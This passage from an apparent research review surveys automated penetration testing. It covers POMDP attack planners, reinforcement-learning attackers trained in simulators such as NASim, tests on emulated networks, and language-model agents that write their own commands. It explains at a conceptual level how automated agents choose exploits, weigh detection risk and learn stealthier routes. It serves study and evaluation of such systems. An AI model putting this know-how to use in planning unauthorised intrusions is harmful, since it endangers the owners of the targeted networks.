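Here rₑ is the value of a newly captured machine, rₜ is a penalty for the time the action takes, and r_d is a penalty for the risk of detection.

After taking action a and observing o, the planner updates its belief from b to b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability that the action led to state s′, before the planner accounts for the observation. The factor O weights this probability by how well s′ fits the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because a given configuration always produces the same result in this model, the update rules out the states that the observation contradicts and rescales the rest.

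In an example from Sarraute's thesis, the planner starts with eight possible configurations, each with a probability of 1/8. A scan that identifies the operating system as Windows XP leaves four, each at 1/4. If the planner instead tries an exploit that works on only one of the eight and it fails, the other seven rise to 1/7 each. The failed exploit provides some information, but less than the scan.

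To set the planner's initial belief, Sarraute and colleagues assumed that the owner had tested the network before and had known every configuration exactly at the time. They estimated how likely each program was to change on any given day and used this to calculate the probability of each configuration, given the number of days since that test. They also gave the planner the network's layout and firewall rules. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that tests its own network every month, but an intruder has no such record. Hoffmann calls the question of how to obtain the initial belief "wide open".

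### What a failed exploit reveals

A small example from Sarraute and colleagues shows what the extra work achieves. An agent controls one machine and has to capture its neighbour. It has two exploits, each for a different program that the neighbour might run. Both exploits work only if a certain protective feature is off. Capturing the machine adds 100 to the agent's score, and every scan or exploit attempt subtracts 10.

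A month ago the protective feature was off and both programs were vulnerable. Since then the owner may have updated any of the three, and the feature is now on with a probability of more than 70%. The agent scans the machine and finds that the first program is running. At this point the second exploit has about a 20% chance of working, so an attempt is worth

0.20 × 100 − 10 = +10

Now suppose that the agent tries the first exploit and it fails. The chance that the second will work drops to about 5%, and an attempt is worth

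0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5

The agent therefore stops and leaves the machine alone.

The chance drops because the first exploit would have worked if the protective feature were off and both programs were still vulnerable, so its failure rules out that case. The second exploit can now succeed only if the feature is off and the owner has updated the first program but not the second, which is unlikely. A planner that used a fixed 20% chance of success for the second exploit would still calculate an average gain of 10 points from trying it, when the actual average is a loss of 5.

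Whether the agent should stop depends on the values assigned to the attempt's cost and to the machine. An attempt is worth making when its chance of success exceeds its cost divided by the machine's value, which is 10% here. If the machine were worth 1,000, an attempt with a 5% chance of success would have an expected value of +40, and the agent would continue. People choose these values, so an agent's apparent caution or persistence partly reflects their choices.

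The same calculation can show that a scan is not worth running. In another of Sarraute's examples, the planner had four exploits, two of which attacked web servers. It first checked whether the target's web port was open. If so, it launched the exploit for Windows without identifying the operating system, because Windows was the most likely one and the extra scan was not worthwhile. If that failed, it tried the exploit for a Linux web server. Core Security's earlier planner could not mix scans with exploits, because the product did all its scanning before planning began.

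### Breaking the problem into single machines

In the simplest version that Sarraute tested, the full calculation worked for at most seven machines. If each machine can be in c conditions, a network of M machines has cᴹ states. Here c was 3, so eight machines gave 3⁸ = 6,561 states, plus one for the end of the attack. The file describing this problem took up 71 megabytes, and the solver ran out of memory while reading it. A computer with more memory could handle only a few more machines, because each one triples the number of states.

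Sarraute and colleagues therefore solved a POMDP for only one machine at a time and combined the answers. Their program first divides the network at its bottlenecks, the groups of machines that every attack on some region has to pass through. It starts with the most remote regions and adds the expected value of attacking each one to the reward for capturing the bottleneck in front of it. The web server in the payroll example may hold nothing of interest, but capturing it lets the attacker reach the file server and the database, so its reward includes what the attacker can expect to gain from them. Where several routes lead to the same place, the program compares them one by one. Within a group of directly connected machines, it works out which to attack first, taking into account that the first capture gives access to the others from behind the firewall. Finally, it solves the small POMDP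 for each machine.

The simplification makes the attack less flexible. An attacker with one promising exploit and ten similar machines to target might do best to try the exploit on all ten before attempting anything else. But the simplified program has to pick one machine to break into first and keep working on it until it succeeds or gives up. The method is designed never to overestimate the value of an attack, so its errors should make the attacker look weaker than it could be.

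Sarraute and colleagues measured the loss by comparing the simplified method with the full calculation on networks of one to six machines. They estimated the quality of each policy from 2,000 simulated attacks. The simplified method's policies scored 1.96% lower on average and 14.1% lower in the worst case, which had six machines and seven exploits. The average loss grew with the number of machines, from nothing measurable for one to 4.37% for six.

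On networks of around 100 machines with around 100 exploits, the simplified method always finished in less than 37 seconds. The full calculation is impossible at that size, so the loss there is unknown, and given the upward trend, it may not stay near 2%. The layout and exploits were realistic, since Core Security used them in its own industrial testing, but the attacks were only simulated. Sarraute and colleagues identified their rough model of software updates as the main weakness. They also left open whether the method was more cost-effective than the one the company was already selling, which scanned everything and planned for the most likely configuration.

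### Who writes the model

Sarraute ends his chapter on POMDPs by admitting that they do not capture all of penetration testing. The configurations an attacker is likely to meet change over time, so an ideal attacker would keep learning their probabilities. If an administrator fights back, the problem becomes a game against an opponent. Six years later, Schwartz argued for reinforcement learning out of a similar concern about keeping models up to date.

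The difficulty remains. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) argues that the success probabilities used in earlier planners are hard to obtain in the real world, and that both classical and POMDP planners struggle with the size and constant change of real networks. According to *CVE2AP* (2026), most approaches that use the standard planning language still assume that people write the attack model by hand. One example is *Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (2026), which plans what an attacker does on a machine after getting in. The researchers wrote its list of facts and actions themselves, based on their own analysis of how attackers behave.

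Language models may automate some of this work. *CVE2AP* uses them to turn published descriptions of vulnerabilities into actions for a planner. This is difficult because each action has to follow the strict rules of the planning language and make sense as part of an attack. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes CHECKMATE, a system in which a language model translates scan results into facts and a classical planner chooses the steps.

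If such methods become reliable, an attacker could obtain an outcome model without writing one or using reinforcement learning. A threshold that applied only to agents trained without an outcome model would then miss planners that can do the same things with a software-generated model.

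## Learning to attack simulated networks without an outcome model

In 2018 Schwartz trained an attacker in a simulator that contained an outcome model the attacker could not see. The attacker learned by trial and error to reach a network's sensitive machines, and after two minutes of training on a laptop it nearly always succeeded. Schwartz knew of no earlier attempt to use reinforcement learning for automated penetration testing. He released a version of the work in 2019 with his supervisor, Hanna Kurniawati. Their simulator, NASim, has become the most widely used in the field, so many later studies share its assumptions.

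### Schwartz's simulator

Schwartz trained the agents in a simulator because virtual machines were too slow. A scan from one virtual machine to another took about a quarter of a second, and an exploit took three to five seconds. The simulator only had to compute whether an attack would succeed, so it ran between 17,000 and 126,000 actions a second, depending on the size of the network.

A simulated network consists of groups of machines separated by firewalls. Each machine runs some of a fixed set of services (programs that other machines can communicate with). The simulator includes only services that the attacker has an exploit for, and exactly one exploit works against each. An attack succeeds if the attacker can reach the machine, the machine runs the targeted service, the firewall allows the traffic and a random draw favors the attacker.

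Schwartz set the success probabilities at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, in proportions based on the complexity ratings of the ten exploits that criminals used most in 2017. The thesis pairs the lowest probability with the lowest complexity, which looks like a mistake because a low rating means an easy attack. An agent trained in a simulator adapts to the simulator's figures even if they are wrong.

Schwartz gave the agents a map of the network, reasoning that a client who orders a test can supply one. The map fixed the list of machines, which also kept the agents' input a constant size. One scan revealed all of a machine's services without error. The agents could learn about the firewalls only by seeing which of their attacks succeeded.

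### Results on three small networks

Schwartz built three test networks. The "standard" one followed a design that Sarraute and colleagues had used for their 2012 planner, and the others represented a company on a single site and a company with several sites. Each had 16 machines, five exploitable services and two sensitive machines. To reach both sensitive machines, the agent had to exploit at least three machines in total. Every action cost one point and each sensitive machine was worth ten, so the best possible score was

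2 × 10 − 3 = 17

An attack ended when the agent had captured both sensitive machines or had used up 500 actions.

Two of the learning agents used Q-learning with a table of values. One explored by occasionally acting at random, and the other favoured actions it had rarely tried. A third agent used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the values, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states. Each agent trained for two minutes on one network and then attacked the same network 30 times. During these attacks, Schwartz had the agents choose at random 5% of the time so that they would not get stuck repeating a useless action. He compared them with an untrained agent that always chose at random.

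| Network | Random agent | Table, random exploration | Table, favouring rarely tried actions | Deep Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Single-site | 97% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Multi-site | 53% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Each percentage is the share of 30 attacks in which the agent captured both sensitive machines, so the difference between 97% and 100% is one attack.

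The neural network agent, which used deep Q-learning, learned at least as much from each practice attack as the table agents did, and far more on the multi-site network, but it ran much more slowly. It completed about 4,000 practice attacks in two minutes, while the table agents completed between 170,000 and 270,000. On the standard network, the table agents settled on a near-perfect route in under ten seconds, and deep Q-learning took about 50 seconds. Practice on this scale seems impractical outside a simulator, because launching one four-second exploit in each of 200,000 practice attacks would take more than nine days.

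The trained agents' best scores were between 15 and 17. An agent that scored 17 took three actions, all of which must have been exploits, so it cannot have scanned anything. It had attacked the same network thousands of times and no longer needed to scan it. A player in the tiger puzzle would likewise soon stop listening if the tiger were always behind the same door.

The learning algorithm succeeded on three different network layouts, which Schwartz took as a sign that the approach is general. However, each agent was tested on the same network it had trained on. The experiment therefore supports the claim that trial and error can replace an outcome model when the attacker can practice on an accurate copy of the target.

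### Why the random agent did so well

On the single-site network, the random agent, which learns nothing, captured both sensitive machines in 97% of attacks, as often as one trained agent and more often than another. Schwartz suggests that the weaker trained agent got stuck when one of its own random actions took it somewhere unfamiliar, but the gap was only two attacks out of 30 and may have been chance.

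The arithmetic makes this less surprising. Five exploits and one scan for each of 16 machines give 96 possible actions, so an agent that picks 500 times at random will try each one about five times. If a machine is within reach and an exploit works on it 80% of the time, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.8/96)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

For an exploit that works 20% of the time, the figure is still about 65%. The agent also has to capture machines in a workable order, which probably explains the lower scores on the other two networks. But failed attempts only lose it points, since the simulator has no defenders to notice them and its machines don't crash.

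The share of attacks that succeed is therefore a poor measure of skill in this simulator, and the number of actions is a better one. Judging by its score of −177, the random agent's best attack on the multi-site network took 197 actions, while the trained agents' best attacks took four or five. On a monitored network, an intruder who needs 197 actions is much more likely to be caught than one who needs five, so the trained agents had learned something of practical value. But reporting only that deep Q-learning succeeded every time would make the task sound harder than it was.

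### How the problem grows

For every service on every machine, the agent's knowledge has one of three values: present, absent or unknown. With E services and M machines, the number of possible states therefore grows in proportion to 3 raised to the power E × M. For Schwartz's networks this gives

3⁵ˣ¹⁶ = 3⁸⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10³⁸

Each additional machine multiplies the total by 3⁵, or 243.

No table could hold that many entries, but an agent attacking one particular network never encounters most of these states. One scan shows which of the five services a machine runs. If each machine is described only by whether it has been scanned and whether it has been captured, 16 machines give 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. An agent trying to reach two particular machines needs only a small fraction of those.

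The agents still did worse once the networks grew large enough. Schwartz generated networks of 3 to 43 machines, with ten configurations at each size, and again allowed two minutes of training. Up to 18 machines, all three learning agents did at least as well as the random one. Beyond that, performance fell rapidly for deep Q-learning and for the table agent that favoured rarely tried actions, although both still solved more than half of the networks with 23 and 28 machines. The table agent with random exploration did well up to 33 machines. At 43, deep Q-learning still did slightly better than the random agent, but both table agents did worse.

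Some of this decline reflects the fixed training time, and Schwartz expected that longer training would help. A more worrying result came from varying the number of exploitable services from 1 to 51 on networks of 18 machines. The table agent with random exploration stayed close to the best possible score, but deep Q-learning did little better than random. Schwartz attributed this to the extra actions, which slowed the neural network and gave it more choices to explore at every step. The result weakens the approach's main attraction, which was keeping up with a growing supply of exploits. Even 51 is a small number, since Core Security's planner already had almost 300 in 2010.

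The 2012 planner handled around 100 machines and 100 exploits in under a minute. The comparison is rough because the two programs solved different versions of the problem, but it suggests how much computation a hand-built outcome model can save.

Later researchers trained agents on much larger simulated networks, partly by splitting each decision into smaller ones, as Schwartz had suggested. *A Layered Reference Model for Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Cody, 2022) lists twelve studies, two of which used networks of 900 and 1,024 machines. In eleven of the twelve, the agent could see the full state. Eight used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scheme for rating flaws. Other researchers wrote the network model by hand or did not explain where its figures came from. Cody warns that a network model based only on vulnerability databases is heavily biased towards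 known flaws, and that few researchers had examined how such models connect to real networks.

### Attacking with incomplete information

In Schwartz's simulator, the state recorded everything the agent had found out, so the agent did not need a memory. In 2025 Simon and colleagues removed this record. Their agents saw only the result of the latest action, not details from earlier scans. A zero in the agent's input could mean either that a machine did not run a certain program or that the agent had not checked.

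They also had the simulator build a new network of five to eight machines for every attack, with different software on each machine, so memorising a route no longer helped. The agent began at the edge of the network and had to discover the rest by scanning. Its goal was full control of two sensitive machines. It had to break into each one with an exploit and then use a second flaw to gain higher privileges.

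Simon and colleagues compared five agents that differed in what they could remember. All five learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly instead of estimating a value for each action.

| Memory | Practice steps before learning levelled off | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 million | Mixed all types of action and needed far more steps than the others |
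| The last few observations | 4 million | Scanned a little and mostly tried exploits in turn |
| A running record of everything found | 1 million | Scanned, then chose a matching exploit |
| A recurrent neural network | 4 million | Scanned, but needed almost twice as many steps as the best agents |
| A transformer, the type of network used in language models | 2 million | Did not scan and tried every exploit in turn |

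The agent with the running record, which works like a human tester's notebook, learned fastest and earned the highest rewards at every network size. This challenges a common assumption in the field that agents need more elaborate designs that learn what to remember, at least for a task that consists largely of collecting facts.

The agent with the running record, the transformer agent and the agent that saw its last few observations all finished in 15 to 20 steps on average. The researchers had to inspect the attacks to discover that one agent was gathering information while another was trying everything. Brute force did well because, with two operating systems and two services, each machine was normally open to one of only four exploits. Trying them in turn takes 2.5 attempts on average, which loses 7.5 points at 3 points per attempt. Two scans at 1 point each, followed by the right exploit,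 lose 5 points. (Both figures ignore the one attempt in ten that failed by chance.) The difference is tiny compared with the 100 points for a sensitive machine. If an attacker had 300 exploits and only one worked, trying them in turn would take about 150 attempts per machine, and scanning would matter a great deal.

To measure the effect of changing the networks, Simon and colleagues also trained the running-record agent on four fixed ones. It scored 195 on those four but failed badly on 100 new networks. When it trained on constantly changing networks, it scored 167 on both the training networks and new ones. This is good evidence that a small agent can learn to investigate a network and not just repeat a route, though doing so lowered its score on familiar networks.

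Even the changing networks had a pattern the agents could use. Four of the five agents did best on networks of seven machines. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the generator, which always put the seventh machine in the same position and so made it easy to find. An agent's skill on "new" networks can therefore come partly from learning how the generator builds them.

The agents still had a lot of help. Their exploits covered every combination of operating system and service, and each worked 90% of the time on a suitable machine. Scans never gave false results, and the generator made sure that there was a route to the sensitive machines. The researchers designed the running record themselves, and they expect it to be unreliable on a network that changes during an attack, because some of the notes would be out of date.

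### Larger networks, new addresses and defenders

In *NASimJax* (2026), Simon and colleagues made the simulator up to 80 times faster, which let an agent practise for a billion steps on networks of 40 machines. Standard algorithms with random training examples still solved only a minority of those networks. When the researchers concentrated an agent's training on instructive networks and added a recurrent neural network to the running record, the agent solved about 72%. It did so despite having trained on densely connected networks, which were the hardest to learn from.

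Agents trained on sparsely connected networks did better on both sparse and dense ones, apparently because shorter attacks made the start of training easier. Only the connections varied in this test, while the range of software and the share of vulnerable programs stayed the same. Simon and colleagues leave out defenders and treat performance on real networks as a separate question.

An agent may also fail after a change that would hardly trouble a human. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated company network of 11 machines in which only the addresses changed. The agents had to find data on a server and send it to a computer on the internet. They practised with five sets of addresses and then faced a sixth.

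Agents that relied on particular addresses did well with the familiar sets of addresses and badly with the new one. Another agent replaced each address with a description, such as a machine with a certain port open, and did much better with the new set. Agents that could keep learning on the new network partly recovered. Language-model agents, which had only written instructions, succeeded most often with the new addresses, though they sometimes repeated themselves or proposed impossible actions. Ondřej and colleagues point out that the simulator supplied the valid actions at each step, so the trained agents did not have to work out which actions were possible.

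Other researchers have tried to make agents transferable by describing networks in more general terms. Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment (2024) found in *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Attack Paths Prediction* that trained agents discovered about 80% of the attack paths in entirely new simulated networks within 1,500 steps. *Scalable and Generalizable RL Agents for Attack Path Discovery* (2025) explains that earlier agents needed retraining for each network because their inputs and outputs were tied to that network's machines and vulnerabilities. It proposes describing every network numerically in the same format.

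*Continuous CyberBattleSim* (2026) presents a simulator that uses language models to help produce these descriptions. It bases its networks on vulnerabilities found by Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to make them more realistic. At each step, according to C-CyberBattleSim's *DRL Agent Spaces*, the agent picks a machine to attack from, a target, a vulnerability and an outcome. An agent with a description of each vulnerability and a menu of outcomes probably starts with some information about what its exploits do. It has no table of success rates, but it has more information than Schwartz's agents, whose exploits were just numbered actions.

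The simulators described so far leave the attacker largely undisturbed. *DYNAS* (Hassan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) added an intrusion-detection system that keeps a record of suspicious activity and can respond by isolating a machine, patching it or monitoring it more closely. Scans could also return false results (up to 7% of the time at the highest difficulty), services could disappear temporarily and actions could time out. The networks had more than 80 machines, nearly half of them sensitive.

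When all these difficulties were present from the start of training, three conventional agents captured an average of only one or two of the around 39 sensitive machines on the main test network. A fourth agent, which first chose a subgoal and then picked actions to achieve it, captured about 30. The conventional agents nearly caught up when the researchers introduced the difficulties gradually, capturing between 27 and 30. On a variant with less reliable exploits and higher action costs, all four agents captured fewer than half of the sensitive machines even after gradual training.

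These results show that agents can learn to operate against an automated defence, but these agents could see how much suspicion each machine had recorded and how much more would trigger a response. Hassan and colleagues argue that authorised testers often have such access, and that an agent cannot learn stealth without some sign of how visible it is. A real intruder would usually have to guess these levels. The simulated defence also followed fixed rules, whereas human defenders can investigate and change their approach.

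### What each agent was given and what it learned

None of the agents in the table below had a list of success probabilities to read, but the amount of other help varied widely.

| Study | What the researchers supplied | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz (2018) | A map, one exploit for every service, error-free scans and a record of all findings | A short route through a network it had practised on |
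| Simon and colleagues (2025) | An exploit for every combination of operating system and service, error-free scans, networks with a guaranteed solution and, for the best agent, a running record | To scan new networks of five to eight machines and choose matching exploits |
| Simon and colleagues (2026) | Similar help, with unsuitable exploits blocked | To attack new arrangements of up to 40 machines, with success that depended heavily on the training networks |
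| Ondřej and colleagues (2026) | The valid actions at each step | Attacks that often failed when addresses changed, unless the agent used descriptions or kept learning |
| C-CyberBattleSim (2026) | Numerical descriptions of machines and vulnerabilities, and a choice of outcomes | Which vulnerability to use, from where and for what purpose |
| Hassan and colleagues (2026) | A fixed exploit list and a view of each machine's alert level | To capture machines despite automated detection, in most cases only after a gradual introduction to it |

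## Whether skills learned in simulation carry over to real software

An agent that captures every machine in a simulator has learned to do well under the simulator's rules. Researchers have tested whether this skill works on real software by having such agents attack emulated networks, made up of virtual machines running real operating systems and services. Success rates in these tests ranged from almost zero to 100%, depending mainly on how closely the agents' training matched the target.

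### Why a skill may not transfer

Simulators simplify an attacker's actions. A human tester can choose among more than ten ways of discovering machines on a network, each dependent on the network's setup. Many simulators merge these into a single action, as Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents*. An agent that learns when to use this action hasn't learned which tool to run or how to read the output. According to *PentestChain* (2026), which presents a testing program based on written rules and language models, agents trained in simulators rarely cope with the exact text that live machines return.

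The simulator's success rates may also be wrong. If exploit B in the earlier Q-learning example worked more often than exploit A on real software, an agent that had stopped learning would keep choosing A.

Most simulators also lack defenders, and many researchers test an agent on the network it trained on. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), which moved trained defensive agents from a simulator to a matching test network, explains that testing on the training network can confirm that an agent found the best policy but cannot show how the agent responds to changes. Most of the studies it found that used simulators for automated defence did not test their agents outside the simulator.

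### Early tests on virtual machines

The first step was to check whether an agent trained in a simulator could operate real tools at all. Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2023) built *NASimEmu*, which pairs a modified version of Schwartz's simulator, NASim, with an emulated network. Software translates each of the agent's choices into a Metasploit command and converts the result into the form the agent saw in training.

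The agent trained on randomly varied simulated networks and then attacked a network of ten virtual machines, counting the router and the attacker's own machine. It broke into the entry machine, used it to find two more groups of machines, and captured a machine in one group that held nothing of interest. It then moved to the other group, took full control of a machine there and recovered the file that stood for sensitive data. The attack took 17 steps. The agent had some help from its training, because every sensitive machine in the simulated networks ran a database program.

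Connections and exploits sometimes failed for no obvious reason, and the agent recovered by trying again. It usually repeated the same action because it had no memory and a failed action left its view of the network unchanged. Retrying works when a failure is due to chance, but against a machine whose owner had fixed the flaw, it would waste time and give a defender more activity to notice.

Janisch and colleagues describe the test as qualitative, and a single run cannot give a success rate. It is also unclear how unfamiliar the network was, because the main text describes its layout as one the agent had trained on, while the appendix names a different layout. The run is good evidence that the simulator's actions can correspond to real ones, but weak evidence about how the agent would perform on new networks.

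Li and colleagues, most of whom worked for Canada's defence research agency, tried to avoid invented success rates by building a simulator from records of attacks on an emulated company network. For each observation o and action a, they estimated the probability of the next observation o′ by counting:

P(o′ | o, a) = (times a led from o to o′) / (times the agent tried a after observing o)

If an action worked in 30 of 40 recorded attempts, the simulator would make it work 75% of the time. This is still an outcome model, but it is based on measurements.

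The agent started with control of one machine, as if a phishing email had already worked, and had to reach the server that manages accounts for the whole network. It chose from 16 actions in an existing tool for attack exercises. Most of these gathered information, obtained passwords or copied the attacker's software to another machine, so the test measured movement through a network more than the use of exploits. Learning directly on the emulated network took 7 to 20 days. In a simulator built from the records of a full training session, three algorithms found the best route in 6 to 26 minutes on average. A simulator built from ten days of random attacks was not good enough.

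An agent trained in a later version of the simulator took the best route in all 50 test runs on the emulated network. But this was the same network that had supplied the records, and nobody defended it. A network's owner can collect such records by attacking a copy for days. An intruder who did the same on the live network would have many chances to get caught before the real attack began.

### Learning the simulator's mistakes

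The clearest measurement of the gap between simulation and real software is Nguyen's (2024) master's thesis, *Realistic Pentesting Training Framework for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. It recreated NASim's standard test networks with virtual machines. The largest network had 16 machines, and the agent had to gain full control of two. All exploits came from Metasploit or similar existing sources, and the networks had no defenders.

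Nguyen trained agents with two versions of Q-learning and gave them up to 2,000 steps per attack. Each pair of figures in the table shows the two versions' results on the 16 virtual machines.

| Where the agents trained | Average successes in ten attacks | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 0.2 and 0 | 1,983 and 2,000 |
| Corrected simulator | 10 and 10 | 26 and 31 |
| The virtual machines themselves | 10 and 10 | 25 and 23 |
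| Nowhere (tried every action in turn) | 10 | 681 |

The agents in the first row had succeeded in every attack in the original simulator. They failed on the virtual machines because they had learned routes that didn't exist on the real network. These routes came from logical errors in the simulator, which let exploits from the internet through a firewall that should have blocked them, revealed services behind firewalls in its scans, and allowed an agent to launch a remote attack on a machine from that same machine.

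Agents trained in the original simulator did as well as any others on three machines. On eight, they still reached the goal but needed an average of 214 steps, compared with 21 in simulation, so a test on only three machines would have missed the problem. Many researchers use NASim, so other studies that relied on the uncorrected version may have the same errors in their results.

Fixing the errors closed almost the whole gap, which suggests that it came from particular faults rather than a general inability of trained agents to handle real machines. However, Nguyen also adapted the attacks and the virtual machines to suit the comparison, and an intruder cannot adapt a target to match a simulator. For instance, one simulated method of gaining higher privileges had no direct real equivalent, so Nguyen substituted another. The simulator's exploits also had a success rate of almost 100%, to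 match virtual machines on which the chosen exploits reliably worked.

The agents that trained on the virtual machines are especially relevant to the threshold question because nobody had written an outcome model for them or for a simulator. They had an exploit list, but the real software determined what each attack did. Training on the largest network took about two hours with one version of Q-learning and four and a half with the other. Schwartz had thought virtual machines too slow for training, but this result shows they are fast enough for a small network. The agents still needed hundreds or thousands of practice attacks on the machines they were later tested on.

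A program that learned nothing also captured both target machines every time (last row of the table), so a perfect success rate alone doesn't show that an agent learned a useful skill. The program took 42 minutes, compared with six or seven for the agents trained on the virtual machines. Training made the attack faster and probably harder to notice, but it wasn't necessary for success on an undefended network with known flaws.

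### Familiar flaws on unfamiliar machines

In *Mind the Gap*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could recognise a known flaw in an unfamiliar setting. They used 20 target machines, each running real software with a different published flaw for which they had a reliable exploit. The agents acted by running scans and Metasploit exploits. For each machine, the researchers made three variants that kept the flaw but changed other details, such as the operating system version or the vulnerable program's port.

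Agents trained on only one version of a machine did badly on the variants. An earlier method called April succeeded on 14% of the variants and standard proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on 44%, although both did well on the original machines. The agents had apparently learned to rely on incidental details of the machines they trained on. A human tester who knows a flaw would usually still recognise it in a variant.

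Zhou and colleagues then had a language model write varied descriptions of each machine, which served as extra simulated training environments. They combined these with a training method intended to help agents adapt quickly. Success on the variants rose to 83% with three extra environments and 92% with five, then stayed about the same with eight. This shows that changes to training can improve how well reinforcement learning transfers, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the added variety from that of the new method because they were introduced together.

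The improvement applied only to flaws the agent had trained on. When the target had a different flaw, the agent had to practise again on that machine, for about 40 minutes on average. Starting from scratch took about 67 minutes, so the earlier training helped. On a live target, however, this practice would consist largely of failed attacks. Zhou and colleagues say their test machines were somewhat idealised and lacked complications such as decoy systems. Each test involved a single machine, so the agents never had to find a route through a network.

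### From one simulator to another

Later researchers have made simulated networks larger and more varied, but have added little evidence about real software. For example, Simon and colleagues trained agents on simulated networks of up to 40 machines, while the emulated networks described above had at most 16.

The newest transfer study, *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026), mostly measures how well agents move between simulators. This is easier to test than a move to real machines and involves a similar difficulty, since each simulator describes networks and actions in its own way. Saika, Du and Piplai trained an agent in one simulator and used it in others without retraining. Software translated the agent's observations and actions into a shared description based on the stages of an attack.

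One of the targets was NetSecGame. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* used the same simulator and found that trained agents could fail when only the addresses changed. A random agent succeeded in 0.2% of attacks in NetSecGame. With the translation, an agent that succeeded in 99.1% of attacks in its original simulator succeeded in 47.4% in NetSecGame. A second agent, which also used a neural network to make the two simulators' observations look alike, succeeded in 60.5% of attacks in its original simulator and 45.2% in NetSecGame.

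Saika and colleagues take the second agent's smaller drop in performance as a sign that its skills are less tied to one simulator. But it did no better than the first agent in NetSecGame, and its drop was smaller mainly because it had done much worse in the original simulator. The neural network mattered more in CyberBattleSim, Microsoft's simulator, which differs more from the original than NetSecGame does. With the network, the agent captured the required eight machines in all 20 attacks, but with the translation alone it captured none.

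Saika and colleagues have much thinner evidence about real software. They compared the mix of actions that agents used with the mix used by an agent running on an emulated network. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two agents use the same mix, was about 0.09 for the translated agents and 0.11 for an untranslated one. This difference is small, and two agents that use the same mix of scans and exploits in a different order can get very different results. Saika and colleagues leave full tests on the emulated network to future work and call direct emulation an open challenge. They expect trouble from exploits that don't match the installed version of a program, delayed or indirect signs of success, and services that behave unpredictably.

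### How close the tests come to a real intrusion

| Test | Real software | Source of the attacks | New to the agent | Defenders | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janisch and colleagues | Yes, 10 virtual machines | Metasploit | Unclear | None | One successful run |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, one emulated company network | An existing attack-exercise tool | No | None | Best route in 50 of 50 runs |
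| Nguyen | Yes, 16 virtual machines | Metasploit and other existing exploits | No | None | Success in every attack |
| Zhou and colleagues | Yes, one machine at a time | Metasploit | New configuration, known flaw | None | 92% of variants |
| Saika and colleagues | Not in the tests of success | Simulated actions | New simulator | None reported | 45% to 100%, depending on the simulator |

Nguyen has the best result for a whole network. It shows that an agent with working exploits and a chance to practise on the target can capture a small, undefended network of real machines without a human choosing the steps. The agents that trained on the virtual machines needed practice instead of the outcome model that Sarraute's planner required for such attacks.

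An intruder usually has neither a copy of the target nor permission to practise on it, so the results of Zhou and colleagues on unfamiliar machines may matter more. Even with a high success rate on single machines, an agent is less likely to complete a longer attack. Suppose it must capture three machines to reach a payroll database, and each has a flaw it has trained on. If it succeeds on each machine independently 92% of the time, it reaches the database in 0.92³, or about 78%, of attacks. At standard PPO's 44% success rate, the figure is about 9%. Neither estimate accounts for the difficulty of finding the route.

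No published test in the table measured success on a network of several real machines that was clearly new to the agent, and none included a defender. Hassan and colleagues found that most of the simulated attackers they tested did badly when they faced an automated defence and unreliable scans from the start of training, so testing on real software with a defender could give very different results.

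The researchers also built or chose targets that the available attacks could defeat. This is reasonable in a study of attack planning, because an agent can't show that it chooses well if every choice fails. But even a perfect score is almost no evidence of how the agent would perform against a hardened target, where the attacker may first have to find a flaw that nobody has fixed.

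## Language-model agents that are not given a list of exploits

The agents described so far chose from a list of attacks that somebody had given them. A language-model agent is a large language model that runs tools and commands over many steps towards a goal, and it works without such a list. It can type any command a human tester could, read the output and write its own programs, so it can look for flaws that nobody has listed. It is the closest real equivalent of the program in the payroll example that wrote its own exploits.

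### From a menu to a command line

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn it into an agent, developers add software that runs the model's commands on a computer and adds the output to the text. The model then writes its next command on the basis of what has happened so far. If h is the record of the attack and a command a consists of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probability that the model writes this command is

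π(a | h) = P(w₁ | h) × P(w₂ | h, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | h, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This is a policy in the same sense as those of Schwartz's agents, but those agents chose from only 96 actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token commands, nearly all of them gibberish.

Success by a language-model agent that is not given a list of exploits is therefore stronger evidence of capability, because it is less likely to happen by chance. On one of Schwartz's networks, an agent acting at random captured both sensitive machines in 97% of attacks. A program that typed random tokens would almost never produce a valid command, let alone break into a machine.

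Language models can find useful actions among so many possibilities because their training data contain many explanations of scans and exploits, of how common programs work, and of how people have attacked those programs before. Zennaro and Erdődi's agent, by contrast, had to learn by trial that it should scan before attacking.

A language-model agent that is not given a list of exploits may still have access to some. It may reproduce published ones from its training data, and testers often give it a computer with standard attack tools installed. Without a list, the agent has no fixed limit on what it can try.

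| | Hand-built planner | Agent trained in a simulator | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Listed scans and exploits | Listed scans and exploits | Any command or program it can write |
| Source of knowledge about exploits | An outcome model that people supply | Practice attacks | Training data, and results during the attack |
| Result of an action | An entry in a fixed format | An entry in a fixed format | Whatever text the tool prints |
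| Needs for a new network | New configuration data | Often more practice | Access to the network and a goal |

### The part reinforcement learning plays

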